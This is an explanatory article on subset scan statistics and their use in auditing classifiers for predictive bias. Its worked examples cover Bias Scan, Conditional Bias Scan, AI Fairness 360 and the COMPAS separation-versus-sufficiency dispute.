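In the example, the two large locations contribute positively when q is between about 1.10 and 1.38, and the small one does when q is between about 1.48 and 3.91. These ranges don't overlap, so the scan compares only two subsets, the large pair and the small location alone, and picks the pair.

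The bonus or penalty can express how likely the analyst thought it was, before seeing the counts, that each location was affected. If that probability is p, the right amount to add is log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero for a probability of one half and about −1.4 for one fifth. This lets a scan include prior knowledge without ruling anything out. Each penalty must belong to a single location, so the method can't include a penalty for an awkward overall shape, for example.

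Speakman and colleagues favour compact clusters by adding an amount h at the centre of a neighbourhood and reducing it steadily to −h at the edge. Setting h = 2 corresponds to a prior probability of 88% at the centre and 12% at the edge. With h = 0, the method is the ordinary localized scan, and with a very large h it becomes a circular scan of half the radius.

They compared the methods on simulated anthrax releases in Allegheny County, in which wind spread the spores over long, narrow areas. The thresholds allowed one false alarm a year. When only half of the victims appeared in the data, the penalised scan detected more attacks than the circular or unpenalised scan. When all of them appeared, the circular scan detected about as many attacks as the penalised scan but located them less accurately. The penalised scan's main advantage was that it worked well across a wide range of neighbourhood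 sizes, while the unpenalised scan did poorly when the size was wrong. This helps analysts who have no past outbreaks for tuning the scan. With about 40 simulated attacks for tuning, the best h was 1.7 or 1.8, depending on how many victims appeared in the data, and the penalised scan also outperformed the other two on attacks not used for tuning.

### Recent work on faster scans

Most of the recent speed-ups restrict the shape of the cluster instead of searching all subsets. In *Sampling for Region-Aggregated Spatial Scan Statistics*, Namjoo, McClelland and colleagues (2026) scan rectangles. The usual method treats a whole county as a single point at its centre, a weakness they try to correct by replacing each county with 20 to 50 random points inside its borders and dividing its cases and baseline among them. A scan of 3,711 US regions took about 0.3 seconds with 50 points per region. FlexScan,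 the software for Tango and Takahashi's flexible scan, took 1,109 seconds, though its time included a significance test and the rectangle scan's did not.

The extra points also helped locate simulated clusters. On a map of New York City with a background rate of 20%, the scan with 50 points per zip code located a cluster well when the cluster's rate was 30%. The scan with one point per zip code needed a rate of about 55% to 60%. These figures probably overstate the benefit on real data, because each added point in the simulation was also another observation of the cluster, whereas dividing a real county's count among 50 points adds no information about its cases.

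Bonnerjee, Karmakar and Michailidis (2026), in *Fast localization of anomalous patches in spatial data under dependence*, also look for rectangles. Their method locates several at once on a grid where neighbouring values are correlated, in time proportional to the number of grid cells. Rakib, Ashton and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Regression Models for Scan Statistics*, search for unusual stretches of a one-dimensional signal whose normal level follows a curve, such as a radio telescope reading. A direct search can take time proportional to the fourth power of the signal's length, but limiting the stretch's width makes the time proportional to the length.

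Heuristics are also still used. *Improving Disease Risk Estimation in Small Areas* (2025) describes GscanStat, a greedy search for clusters of any shape in space and time, such as irregular outbreaks. It only approximates the most likely cluster.

### Yes-or-no outcomes and other kinds of list

Ranking by the ratio of count to baseline does not work for every score. It can fail for expectation-based binomial scores, which apply when each location has a fixed number of people and each person either is or isn't a case. Speakman and colleagues give an example with three groups:

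| Group | People | Expected cases | Observed cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 5.0 |
| B | 40 | 8 | 25 | 3.1 |
| C | 40 | 4 | 12 | 3.0 |

The best subset is A and C, although B has a higher ratio than C. Group A is so large that it pushes the best value of q to nearly 5. Multiplying by q raises B's expected rate from 20% to almost 100%, but 15 people in B are not cases. It raises C's expected rate from 10% to about 50%, which fits C's 12 cases out of 40 much better than 10% does.

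The correct ranking sorts the groups by the value of q at which each group's contribution falls back to zero. With this ranking, N scores are again guaranteed to be enough. Speakman and colleagues prove this for every expectation-based score based on a distribution in the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Poisson and the binomial. The binomial case matters for audits because a loan applicant either defaults or does not, and a model may give different applicants very different probabilities.

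Neither proof requires the items to be places. Neill points out that a health department with several kinds of data, such as hospital visits and medicine sales, can fix the kinds of data and rank the locations, or the reverse. Each step is fast, but trying every combination of locations and kinds of data is slow. A table of predictions has the same problem, since each attribute has its own list of values.

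## Scanning a classifier's predictions for the worst-fitted subgroup

Bias Scan searches a table of predictions for the subgroup whose outcomes depart most from the classifier's predicted probabilities. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2017) combines a new score with the multidimensional subset scan. The score compares outcomes with predicted odds, and the scan runs the fast search on one attribute at a time. An auditor needs only each person's predicted probability, outcome and attributes.

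Zhang and Neill measure what they call predictive bias, a mismatch between a subgroup's predictions and its outcomes. The scan does not compare how different groups are treated, so it can miss some of what people mean by unfairness.

### Preparing the table

The auditor should use records the model was not trained on, because a flexible model can fit its training records so closely that its errors disappear there. For example, if a model predicted the default rate it had memorised for each combination of attributes, predicted and observed defaults would match exactly in every subgroup of its training data. Every subgroup would then score zero, however badly the model predicted for new applicants.

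The attributes do not have to be inputs to the model. If a lender leaves sex out of its model, an auditor can still scan by sex. But each extra attribute multiplies the number of subgroups, which makes real bias harder to detect and the search slower. *Model-free feature selection to facilitate automatic discovery of divergent subgroups* (Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues, 2022) ranked the 109 attributes in a set of insurance claims by how unevenly their values related to the outcome. A scan of about the top 20 took a sixteenth of the time and flagged nearly the same records as a scan of all 109. Those scans looked for unusual outcomes rather than a model's errors. An attribute can be strongly related to the outcome and cause no bias because the model already accounts for it well, so an auditor who wants to shorten a bias scan this way should rank attributes by their relation to the model's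 errors.

The search works on categories, so the auditor has to group continuous values such as age into bands. The cut points limit what the scan can find. Suppose a model gives everyone under 30 a default probability of 0.2, which is right except for 100 people aged 18 to 21, of whom 30 default. With a separate band for ages 18 to 21, those people score 2.8 on the measure described below. If the youngest band runs from 18 to 29 and holds 400 people, it has 90 defaults against 80 expected and scores only 0.8. Bands can also be too narrow, because each then holds few people. The auditor should choose the bands before seeing any results, as with the maximum size of a circle on a map.

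### The Bernoulli odds score

The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.6 has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Zhang and Neill's null hypothesis is that the predicted odds are correct for everyone. The alternative hypothesis is that the true odds are q times the predicted odds in subgroup S and equal to the predicted odds outside it. Multiplying the odds instead of the probabilities keeps the adjusted probabilities between 0 and 1. For example, doubling a probability of 0.6 would give 1.2, but doubling its odds gives 3, which is a probability of 0.75.

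Write pᵢ for the predicted probability of person i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Multiplying the odds by q changes the probability to

q pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ)

For someone who had the outcome, the likelihood ratio is this probability divided by pᵢ, or q/(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ). For someone who did not, it is 1/(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ). The logarithm in both cases is yᵢ log q − log(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ). If outcomes are independent, the logarithms add up over the subgroup. With C for the number of people in S who had the outcome, the score is

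F(S) = the maximum over q of [C log q − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ)]

The best q makes the adjusted probabilities in S add up to C. A computer usually has to find q numerically, but if everyone in S has the same predicted probability, q is the observed odds divided by the predicted odds.

The model underestimates the subgroup's risk when q is above 1 and overestimates it when q is below 1. The auditor scans for each direction separately. In lending, applicants miss out on loans or better rates when the model overestimates their risk, and the lender loses money when the model underestimates it.

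Because the score is expectation-based, the scan may return most of the table if a model underestimates everyone's risk. To look for subgroups with errors beyond this general underestimation, the auditor can recalibrate the predictions overall and scan again.

### Finding the best values of one attribute

For a fixed q, each attribute value adds its own amount to the score, as each location did in the penalised scan of Speakman and colleagues. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) set out the resulting search step by step in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*. Suppose an auditor is looking for underestimated risk among women under 25 and is deciding which of four districts to include. Each district has 100 of these women, all with a predicted default probability of 0.2.

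| District | Defaults (20 expected) | Contribution is positive for q between |
|---|---|---|
| North | 35 | 1 and 4.39 |
| South | 28 | 1 and 2.36 |
| East | 22 | 1 and 1.27 |
| West | 15 | Never |

The ends of these ranges divide the possible values of q into intervals. The search scores one combination per interval, made up of the districts with positive contributions there:

- For q from 1 to 1.27, it scores North, South and East together, which gives 5.96.
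- For q from 1.27 to 2.36, it scores North and South, which gives 7.36.
- For q from 2.36 to 4.39, it scores North alone, which gives 6.09.

North and South together have the highest score. None of the 12 unscored combinations can exceed it, because at any combination's best q, dropping the districts that lower the score and adding any that raise it produces one of the three combinations already scored.

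In this example every range starts at 1, because multiplying the odds by 1 changes nothing and so every contribution there is zero. The scan then needs to check at most n combinations of an attribute's n values. A penalty on each value moves the start of each range above 1, so the ranges can have 2n different endpoints, with 2n − 1 intervals between them. Boxer and colleagues give 2n − 1 as the general limit, out of 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty combinations. That is 7 of 15 combinations for four values and 19 of 1,023 for ten.

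### Moving from one attribute to the next

The multidimensional subset scan repeats this search across the whole table:

1. Start with some set of values for every attribute.
2. Pick an attribute at random and put all its values back, leaving the other attributes as they are.
3. Find the best combination of its values with the interval search, and keep it if it raises the score.
4. Go on to another attribute, and stop when a pass through all of them brings no improvement.

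The score never falls, and there are finitely many subgroups, so the process ends. But it ends at a local optimum, a subgroup that no change to a single attribute can improve. A better subgroup may differ in two attributes. Suppose each cell of the following table has 100 people with a predicted default probability of 0.2, so the expected number of defaults in each cell is about 20.

| Defaults | Women | Men |
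|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 32 | 12 |
| 25 and over | 12 | 36 |

The whole population has 92 defaults against 80 expected and scores 1.09. Restricting the subgroup to men, or to people aged 25 and over, lowers the score to 0.95, and restricting it to women or to people under 25 lowers it to 0.24. A search that starts with everyone therefore stops immediately, even though men aged 25 and over score 6.88. A search that starts from women under 25 also stops without moving, at a score of 3.99.

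The remedy is to restart the search many times from random sets of values and keep the best result. In Boxer and colleagues' version, the first start includes everyone and the later ones are random. They cite a proof by McFowland and colleagues that a similar scan, given enough restarts, has a high probability of coming close to the best subgroup, but no fixed number of restarts guarantees this. Boxer and colleagues used 500 restarts in their case study of about 6,000 defendants, and 150 restarts took about 90 seconds. An auditor can check whether there were enough restarts by repeating the search with different random starts. If the top subgroup changes, the search needs more restarts.

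### The complexity penalty

The highest-scoring subgroup may be too complicated to use, such as people in eleven occupations, four age bands and six districts. Some of those values will be included only because their outcomes differed by chance from the predictions in the direction being tested. A complexity penalty subtracts an amount from the score for each value in the description, so a value stays in only if it raises the score by more than its penalty. An attribute with all its values included adds no penalty, because the description does not need to mention it.

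Zhang and Neill do not penalize an attribute restricted to one value, while Boxer and colleagues penalize it like any other. Suppose the penalty in the district example is 1 per value. Under Boxer and colleagues' rule, North and South together score 7.36 − 2 = 5.36 and still beat North alone, which scores 6.09 − 1 = 5.09. Under Zhang and Neill's rule, North alone has no penalty and wins by 6.09 to 5.36. Their rule also allows a long description without penalty if every attribute in it has just one value.

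The penalty fits into the interval search because it reduces each value's contribution by a fixed amount. With a penalty of 1, South contributes positively only for q between about 1.16 and 2.06, and East drops out because its contribution before the penalty never exceeds 0.12. The program has to score the exempt combinations separately because the exemptions do not fit into the search in the same way.

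No single penalty size is correct. Zhang and Neill suggest comparing score with complexity at several settings and looking for the point where further simplification starts to lower the score much more. Choosing that point is a judgement about readability as much as statistics, and an auditor should report the other settings too.

### The scan of COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. US judges commonly use it to decide whether to release someone before trial. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published data on COMPAS scores and an analysis arguing that the tool's mistakes fell more heavily on Black defendants. Zhang and Neill scanned 6,172 people from this dataset, using their age, race, sex, number of prior offences, type of charge and risk score. The outcome was reoffending within two years, but Boxer and colleagues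 point out that this was measured by new arrests. Police arrest some kinds of people more readily than others, so an apparent error in the predictions may partly reflect how police make arrests.

COMPAS gives scores from one to ten, so Zhang and Neill converted each score into a probability with a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. They fitted it to the same defendants they then scanned, which breaks the rule against scanning training data, but overfitting is limited because they estimated only ten numbers from 6,172 people. Fitting the model this way makes predictions and outcomes agree on average at each score. If the scan finds a subgroup whose risk is underestimated, the model must therefore overestimate the risk of other people with the same scores.

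The first scans found subgroups defined by number of prior offences. Among defendants with more than five, the average predicted rate was 0.60 and the observed rate was 0.72. Among those with none, the predicted rate was 0.38 and the observed rate was 0.29.

The first of these scores can be worked out roughly by hand, by treating all 1,215 defendants with more than five priors as if they had a predicted probability of exactly 0.60. The predicted odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 and the observed odds are 0.72/0.28 = 2.57, so q = 1.71. About 875 of the defendants were rearrested, where the model predicted 729. The score is then

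875 log 1.714 − 1,215 log(0.40 + 1.714 × 0.60) = 471.6 − 433.4 = 38.2

The individual predictions vary around 0.60. Because the logarithm curve bends downwards, this variation can only make the second term smaller than if every prediction were 0.60, so the exact score should be somewhat higher. Rounding in the published rates could also move the score by several points either way.

Zhang and Neill next refitted the model to use prior offences as well as the risk score, then scanned again, because the strong pattern in prior offences could have hidden weaker ones. They found that the refitted model underestimated the risk of men under 25, whatever their race or charge, and overestimated the risk of a small group of women charged with misdemeanours (less serious offences). Both findings were significant in a test that simulated outcomes from the model's predictions (p < 0.005 for the men and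 p = 0.035 for the women).

| Subgroup | People | Predicted | Observed | q, by hand | Score, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 priors | 1,215 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.71 | 38 |
| No priors | 2,085 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 37 |
| Men under 25 (refitted model) | 1,101 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 22 |
| Women with misdemeanour charges and certain scores (refitted model) | 202 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 14 |

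The women have by far the largest gap between prediction and outcome, yet the lowest score, because there are so few of them. The 2,085 people with no priors have the smallest gap and almost the highest score. Auditors could reasonably rank these findings differently depending on whether they care more about severe errors or widespread ones. The scan's ranking is a compromise between the two, based on the strength of the evidence.

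Zhang and Neill also report the two later subgroups with and without the penalty. Without it, the underestimated subgroup was defined by four attributes, including race and the COMPAS score, and scored 28.6. With it, the subgroup was defined as men under 25 and scored 24.5. The penalty reduced the overestimated subgroup's description from five attributes to three, removing race and prior offences, and lowered its score only from 17.0 to 16.0. Race evidently added little in either case, so an auditor who ran only the unpenalised scan might have reported a racial pattern on weak evidence.

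Even with the penalty, the search limited the last subgroup to women with COMPAS scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. There is no obvious reason for the model to overestimate risk at 3 and 6 but not at 4 and 5. The search treats the ten scores as unordered labels and can pick any combination of them, so it probably selected the ones where rearrests happened to be lowest. The evidence that the model overestimates risk for some women charged with misdemeanours is stronger than the evidence for this particular list of scores, and the true gap is probably smaller than 17 percentage points.

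Zhang and Neill found no significant predictive bias along racial lines. This is compatible with ProPublica's main complaint that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to get a high-risk label than white defendants who did not. A model can have that fault and still predict each group's average reoffending rate correctly.

### Borrowers with several late payments

Zhang and Neill also scanned a model of credit delinquency, using a public dataset from the prediction-contest website Kaggle. They trained this classifier themselves with lasso regression, which drops weak predictors by shrinking their weights to zero. The subgroup whose risk the model most overestimated consisted of 825 people, about 1.7% of the dataset. Its members had used more than 15% of their credit limit and had made at least one payment 30–59 days late, one 60–89 days late and one 90 or more days late. The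 model gave them an average delinquency probability of 0.90, but the observed rate was 0.79 (p < 0.01).

A plausible explanation is that the three kinds of lateness give overlapping warnings, so a regression that adds up their separate effects can count much the same information three times. The error is larger when measured in odds. The predicted probability of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 and the observed rate of 0.79 to odds of 3.8, so the predicted odds for these borrowers were more than double the observed odds.

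How much the overestimate matters depends on how a lender uses the predictions. A lender that turns away anyone with a predicted risk above 50%, well above the dataset's average rate of 15%, would refuse most of these people with or without the correction. But the correction would make a big difference to a lender that acts on the riskiest 1%. Of the 496 people in that top 1%, 470 came from the overestimated subgroup. After Zhang and Neill corrected the predictions by multiplying the subgroup's odds by a constant, only 286 of its members still ranked there.

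In the same data, Zhang and Neill found a subgroup that the ordinary score would miss. The model was overconfident, giving some members probabilities that were too low and others probabilities that were too high, but these errors cancelled in the average, so the predicted and observed rates were both 61%. To find such errors, Zhang and Neill compared the number of misclassified people with the number the predictions imply. If a model gives ten people a probability of 0.9 and labels them all positive, it should be wrong about one of them. Being wrong about three would be a sign of overconfidence.

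The scan was also run on other data, including police stops, incomes and medical diagnoses, with several types of classifier. For every type, it found significant subgroups in some of the datasets. The biases kept their direction in held-out data but were smaller, as expected after a search for the most extreme result.

### The scan in AI Fairness 360

Auditors can run the search with Bias Scan, which is included in IBM's open-source toolkit AI Fairness 360, now part of the LF AI Foundation. Bias Scan is the toolkit's only method for finding biased subgroups, according to the comparison of fairness software in *humancompatible.detect* (2025), which introduces a competing package.

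The user supplies a table of attributes, the true outcomes and the model's predictions, and chooses whether to look for predictions that are too high or too low. The function returns the highest-scoring subgroup and its score. Besides the Bernoulli score, it offers others for counts and continuous outcomes, such as the length of a hospital stay. The documentation, AI Fairness 360's *aif360.sklearn.detectors.MDSS_bias_scan*, gives several defaults that an auditor should know about:

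- The search uses ten random starts, against the 500 that Boxer and colleagues used.
- The penalty is 10⁻¹⁷, which is effectively none, so the subgroups may have long descriptions.
- If the user leaves out the predictions, the function compares each subgroup with the average outcome instead. Tadesse and colleagues use the scan in this way to find people at unusually high or low risk, but the result then contains no information about a model.

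The function has no option for a significance test. To learn whether a score is unusual, the auditor has to write a loop that simulates outcomes and repeats the scan.

The AI Fairness 360 tutorial contains a mistake that is easy to copy. It scans 1,443,140 synthetic records of people who saw an advertisement, with 2,374 actual clicks and 2,367 predicted ones. The scan selects people who do not own a home, have an income that is unknown or above $100,000, and live in an area that is urban or unknown. The tutorial reports 1,907 predicted clicks and 281 actual ones in this subgroup, and concludes that the model greatly overestimates the subgroup's clicks.

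But the tutorial gives the scan the model's yes-or-no labels, although the table also has a column of predicted probabilities. The Bernoulli score does not work with labels, because a prediction of exactly 0 or 1 has odds of zero or infinity, which multiplying by q does not change. The formula reduces to the surplus of predicted over actual clicks times −log q, which grows without limit as q approaches zero. Every subgroup with a surplus would have an infinite score unless the program sets a minimum for q, and in that case the scan looks for the largest surplus. The published figures fit this explanation, since the chosen subgroup has a surplus of 1,626 clicks, slightly more than the 1,612 for all people who do not own a home.

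The labels also exaggerate the model's predictions, because the tutorial counts anyone with a probability above about 0.365 as a predicted click. If 1,000 people each have a probability of 0.4 and the model is calibrated, about 400 of them will click, but the labels add up to 1,000. The model in the tutorial may well be biased, but an auditor would have to scan the probabilities to find out. The tutorial also runs the search from a single starting point, so it may stop far from the best subgroup, as the example with two attributes shows.

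The software has changed little in recent years. Piwheels' *aif360* dates the latest version, 0.6.1, to 8 April 2024, and DepScope, which tracks software packages, still listed it as the latest in May 2026. The project's instructions cover Python 3.8 to 3.11, so an auditor with a newer version may need to install an older one to run the scan. People still use the software. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360* shows about 21,600 downloads in one month, but also 210 open issues and only two code changes in the preceding year.

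## Choosing which kind of unfairness to scan for

A bias scan finds the subgroup that departs most from an expected rate, and choosing that rate is the auditor's main decision about fairness. Bias Scan uses the model's own predicted probabilities as the expected rate, so it finds miscalibration. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, describe a scan for false positives that keeps only the people whose true outcome was negative. It replaces their outcomes with the model's yes-or-no labels and their predicted probabilities with the average false positive rate. The same search then finds subgroups that the model wrongly labels positive unusually often.

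Bias Scan does not test whether a model treats a protected class, such as Black people or women, differently from comparable people outside it. Suppose a lender's model gives all women a default probability of 0.3, but 30% of Black women and 40% of other women default. A scan for overestimated risk would not flag Black women, because the predictions for them are accurate, even though they get the same terms as women who default more often.

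Boxer and colleagues developed Conditional Bias Scan for this kind of comparison. The auditor names a protected class, and the scan looks for the subgroup within it that the model treats most differently from matching people outside the class. For example, it might compare Black women under 25 with non-Black women under 25.

### The four steps of Conditional Bias Scan

The auditor first chooses an event to compare across groups and a conditioning variable, whose value people must share for the comparison to be fair. The options for both are the true outcome, the predicted probability, and the yes-or-no recommendation based on that probability, such as a high-risk label. Conditioning on the true outcome tests separation, which requires that people with the same outcome receive the same predictions on average, whatever their group. Conditioning on the model's output tests sufficiency, which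 requires that people with the same prediction have the same outcome rate across groups.

| | Predicted probabilities | Yes-or-no recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Among people with the same outcome, is the average predicted risk the same in both groups? | Among people with the same outcome, does the model label the same share high-risk? |
| Sufficiency | Among people with the same predicted risk, does the same share reoffend? | Among people with the same label, does the same share reoffend? |

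The auditor can also restrict the scan to one value of the conditioning variable. For example, a separation scan of recommendations compares false positive rates if it includes only people who did not reoffend.

The second step estimates how likely the event would be for each member of the protected class if membership made no difference. This estimate has to come from people outside the class, who may differ from members in age, sex or other attributes. Boxer and colleagues therefore use a regression to estimate each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with their other attributes belongs to the protected class. They weight each person outside the class by p/(1 − p), where p is the propensity score, so that people who resemble the protected class count for more. The auditor then fits a second regression to these weighted records, predicting the event from the attributes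 and the conditioning variable, and applies it to the protected class.

Suppose a protected class has 100 borrowers, 80 of them under 25, and the comparison group has 250, 50 of them under 25. All of them repaid their loans. In the comparison group, the model wrongly labels 40% of the younger borrowers and 10% of the older ones as likely defaulters, which is 16% overall. Weighting the younger borrowers by 80/50 = 1.6 and the older ones by 20/200 = 0.1 gives the comparison group the same age mix as the protected class. Its false positive rate is then 34%. If the protected class has a rate of 36%, age explains 18 points of the 20-point gap between the groups.

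In the third step, the auditor runs the multidimensional subset scan on the protected class alone, with these estimates in place of the model's predictions. Three of the four scan types use the Bernoulli odds score. The separation scan for predicted probabilities needs a different score because its event is a probability instead of a yes-or-no result. For each person, Δ is the log-odds of the actual prediction minus the log-odds of the expected one. The score for a subgroup of n people is (ΣΔ)²/(2nσ²), where σ is the standard deviation of Δ when there is no bias, provided the average Δ is in the direction the auditor is scanning for. In the fourth step, the auditor tests the highest score by shuffling membership of the protected class and repeating the scan.

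The second step is the most fragile. If the regression omits an interaction between age and sex, its estimates may be wrong for young women, and the scan will search for whichever subgroup has the largest error. Boxer and colleagues advise users to check the estimates. The choice of attributes also determines who counts as comparable. An auditor who matches people on prior offences, for instance, will miss any unfairness that works through longer criminal records.

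### Opposite findings in COMPAS

Boxer and colleagues scanned the same 6,172 COMPAS defendants as Zhang and Neill, treating a score of 5 or more as a high-risk label. The separation scans looked for higher predictions among people who did not reoffend. The sufficiency scans looked for less reoffending than among other people with the same score or label. Some of the results for labels were:

| Protected class | Rate compared | Highest-scoring subgroup | Subgroup's rate | Comparison group's rate | Score |
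|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | False positives | Men | 0.44 | 0.19 | 100.9 |
| Black | Reoffending among those labelled high-risk | Aged 25 and over, 0–5 priors | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.3 |
| Under 25 | False positives | Charged with felonies | 0.55 | 0.29 | 149.2 |
| 25 and over | Reoffending among those labelled high-risk | Men with 0–5 priors | 0.52 | 0.67 | 52.9 |

Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS labeled 44% of Black men and 19% of other men high-risk. The gap is nearly as large among all defendants who did not reoffend, at 42% for Black defendants and 20% for others, so the narrower subgroup adds only a little to what ProPublica had already reported. The sufficiency scans found no significant bias against Black defendants.

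The published false positive rates are raw, while the score uses the weighted estimates. Working backwards from the score of 100.9 gives an expected rate of at least about 25% for the Black men, so matching explains part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) also found that adjustment reduces the gap but does not remove it. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and type of charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

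The two scans' findings on age conflict. According to the separation scan, COMPAS is too harsh on people under 25 charged with felonies. According to the sufficiency scan, it is too harsh on men aged 25 and over with few priors, because they reoffend less often than younger men with the same label. Changing the scores cannot easily solve both problems, because lowering the older men's scores to match their reoffending would also lower their false positive rate, widening the gap in that rate between older and younger defendants.

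Prior offences produce a similar conflict. Zhang and Neill found that predictions based on COMPAS scores underestimated the risk of defendants with more than five priors, so by that standard the tool is too lenient with them. But among defendants who did not reoffend, 66% of those with more than five priors had a high-risk label, compared with 26% of the rest. This disparity scores 125.5 in the separation scan, higher than the disparity for Black men.

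### How both sides of the COMPAS dispute could be right

ProPublica's dispute with Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, was largely a dispute between separation and sufficiency. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* includes these figures for Black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, labelled low-risk | 990 | 1,139 |
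| Did not reoffend, labelled higher-risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, labelled low-risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, labelled higher-risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffending among those labelled higher-risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the tool's error rates. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label was about equally predictive for both races. ProPublica agreed that about 60% of defendants of either race labelled higher-risk reoffended, but objected that the tool's mistakes still affected the two races unequally.

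Northpointe also objected that ProPublica counted medium scores as higher-risk. But when ProPublica counted only high scores, it found that Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating.

Chouldechova showed why the two findings go together. Let p be a group's base rate, the proportion who reoffend. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the proportion of labelled people who reoffend, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. In any group,

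FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from counting the same people in two ways. In ProPublica's data, the base rate is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The formula gives 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448 for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235 for white defendants. Both results match the table.

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the classifier makes no false positives or flags no reoffenders. If COMPAS had a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% for both races, its false positive rate would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

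The PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate therefore cannot all be equal across the two groups. Chouldechova considers lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level while keeping the PPV at the white level of 59%. COMPAS would then miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. If both groups instead had the white error rates and the PPV could differ, the same formula implies that about 70% of labelled Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 59% of labelled white defendants. A sufficiency scan would probably report this as a bias against white defendants. Chouldechova thinks this second option may be better in some cases, and notes that even a small difference in PPV allows a wide range of error rates.

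The best argument for separation is that false positives can harm people who would not have reoffended. If a high-risk label always adds ten days in jail, the gap in ProPublica's data means that, among defendants who do not reoffend, Black defendants spend an average of 2.1 more days in jail than white defendants, whatever causes the gap. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, and then a mistakenly low score may be the harmful error. An auditor should know what happens to people with each label before choosing which error rate to scan.

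If a score satisfies sufficiency across groups, a judge can read a score of 7 the same way for every defendant. If it doesn't, the same score overstates some people's risk relative to others'. But sufficiency doesn't limit how many people in a group receive a false label. It also depends heavily on the recorded reoffending rate. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error raised the two-year rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, which changed the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

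Likelihood ratios do not settle the dispute either. The share of reoffenders labelled higher-risk, divided by the share of non-reoffenders with that label, was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* takes this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But by ProPublica's own counts, 59% of white defendants labelled higher-risk reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with that label. The label raises the odds of reoffending more for white defendants, but they start from a lower base rate.

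### When a difference in base rates looks like bias

A separation scan can report a subgroup even when the model predicts its risk correctly. Boxer and colleagues showed this by taking people's attributes from the COMPAS data and simulating their outcomes and predictions. In each of 100 datasets, they picked a protected class and a subgroup of it at random. They raised or lowered the subgroup's true and predicted log-odds by the same amount, which keeps the predictions well calibrated. An increase of 0.5 raises a 50% risk to 62%.

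When the subgroup's risk was higher than that of matching people outside the class, both separation scans detected it, but the sufficiency scan for predicted probabilities did not. The sufficiency scan for recommendations also missed higher risk, but it did report subgroups with much lower risk. It reported them because a yes-or-no label hides differences in risk. If the cut-off is 50%, people with risks of 45% and 10% get the same low-risk label, and the scan wrongly flags the second group's lower outcome rate as bias.

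An auditor who finds a disparity under separation should compare base rates and, if the model provides probabilities, run a sufficiency scan on them. If that scan finds nothing, different base rates may explain the disparity. The disparity may still be unacceptable, because the harm to people with false labels is the same whatever the cause.

A sufficiency scan can miss a biased model. Suppose 20% of young women default, whatever their race. A model that uses only the attributes in the table gives young Black women a default probability of 0.4 and other young women 0.2. All the young women in the comparison group have the same prediction, so their records contain no evidence of how default rates change with the prediction. The best estimate of the default rate for young Black women is therefore 20%. This matches their actual rate, so the scan finds no bias.

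Boxer and colleagues prove that this problem arises when base rates are equal and the predictions contain no information about outcomes beyond what the attributes provide. In their simulations, sufficiency scans became much less accurate at finding inflated predictions as the data approached these conditions. Bias Scan avoids this problem because it compares the prediction of 0.4 directly with the default rate of 20%. An auditor looking for overestimated risk in a protected class should run both types of scan.

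### Allowing for base rates in part

Menghani and colleagues look for a compromise between requiring equal error rates and accepting any disparity that accompanies a difference in base rates. Suppose everyone in group A has a 51% risk of reoffending, everyone in group B has a 49% risk, and the model predicts both risks correctly. With a cut-off of 50%, the false positive rate is 100% in group A and zero in group B. A test that accepts any disparity accompanied by a difference in risk would pass this model. Menghani and colleagues argue that a two-point difference in risk cannot justify such different treatment, but that a difference between 99% and 1% could.

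They call an excessive gap "insufficiently justified disparate impact". For false positives, a subgroup S passes their test if

FPR(S) − FPR(others) ≤ λ × (p(S) − p(others))

Here p is the average true risk among people who did not reoffend, and λ is a number the auditor chooses. If λ is 2, a 10-point difference in risk justifies up to a 20-point difference in false positive rates. A subgroup with lower risk than everyone else must not have a higher false positive rate. A parallel test applies to true positive rates.

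The formula comes from an assumption about costs. Labelling someone with risk p as high-risk avoids a false negative with probability p and causes a false positive with probability 1 − p. The expected net benefit is therefore

p × cost(FN) − (1 − p) × cost(FP) = −cost(FP) + p × (cost(FP) + cost(FN))

The benefit rises in a straight line with risk. Menghani and colleagues assume that the social cost of a disparity also rises in a straight line with its size, and they require the extra benefit of labelling a higher-risk subgroup to outweigh this cost. This gives

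λ = (cost(FP) + cost(FN)) / cost(disparity)

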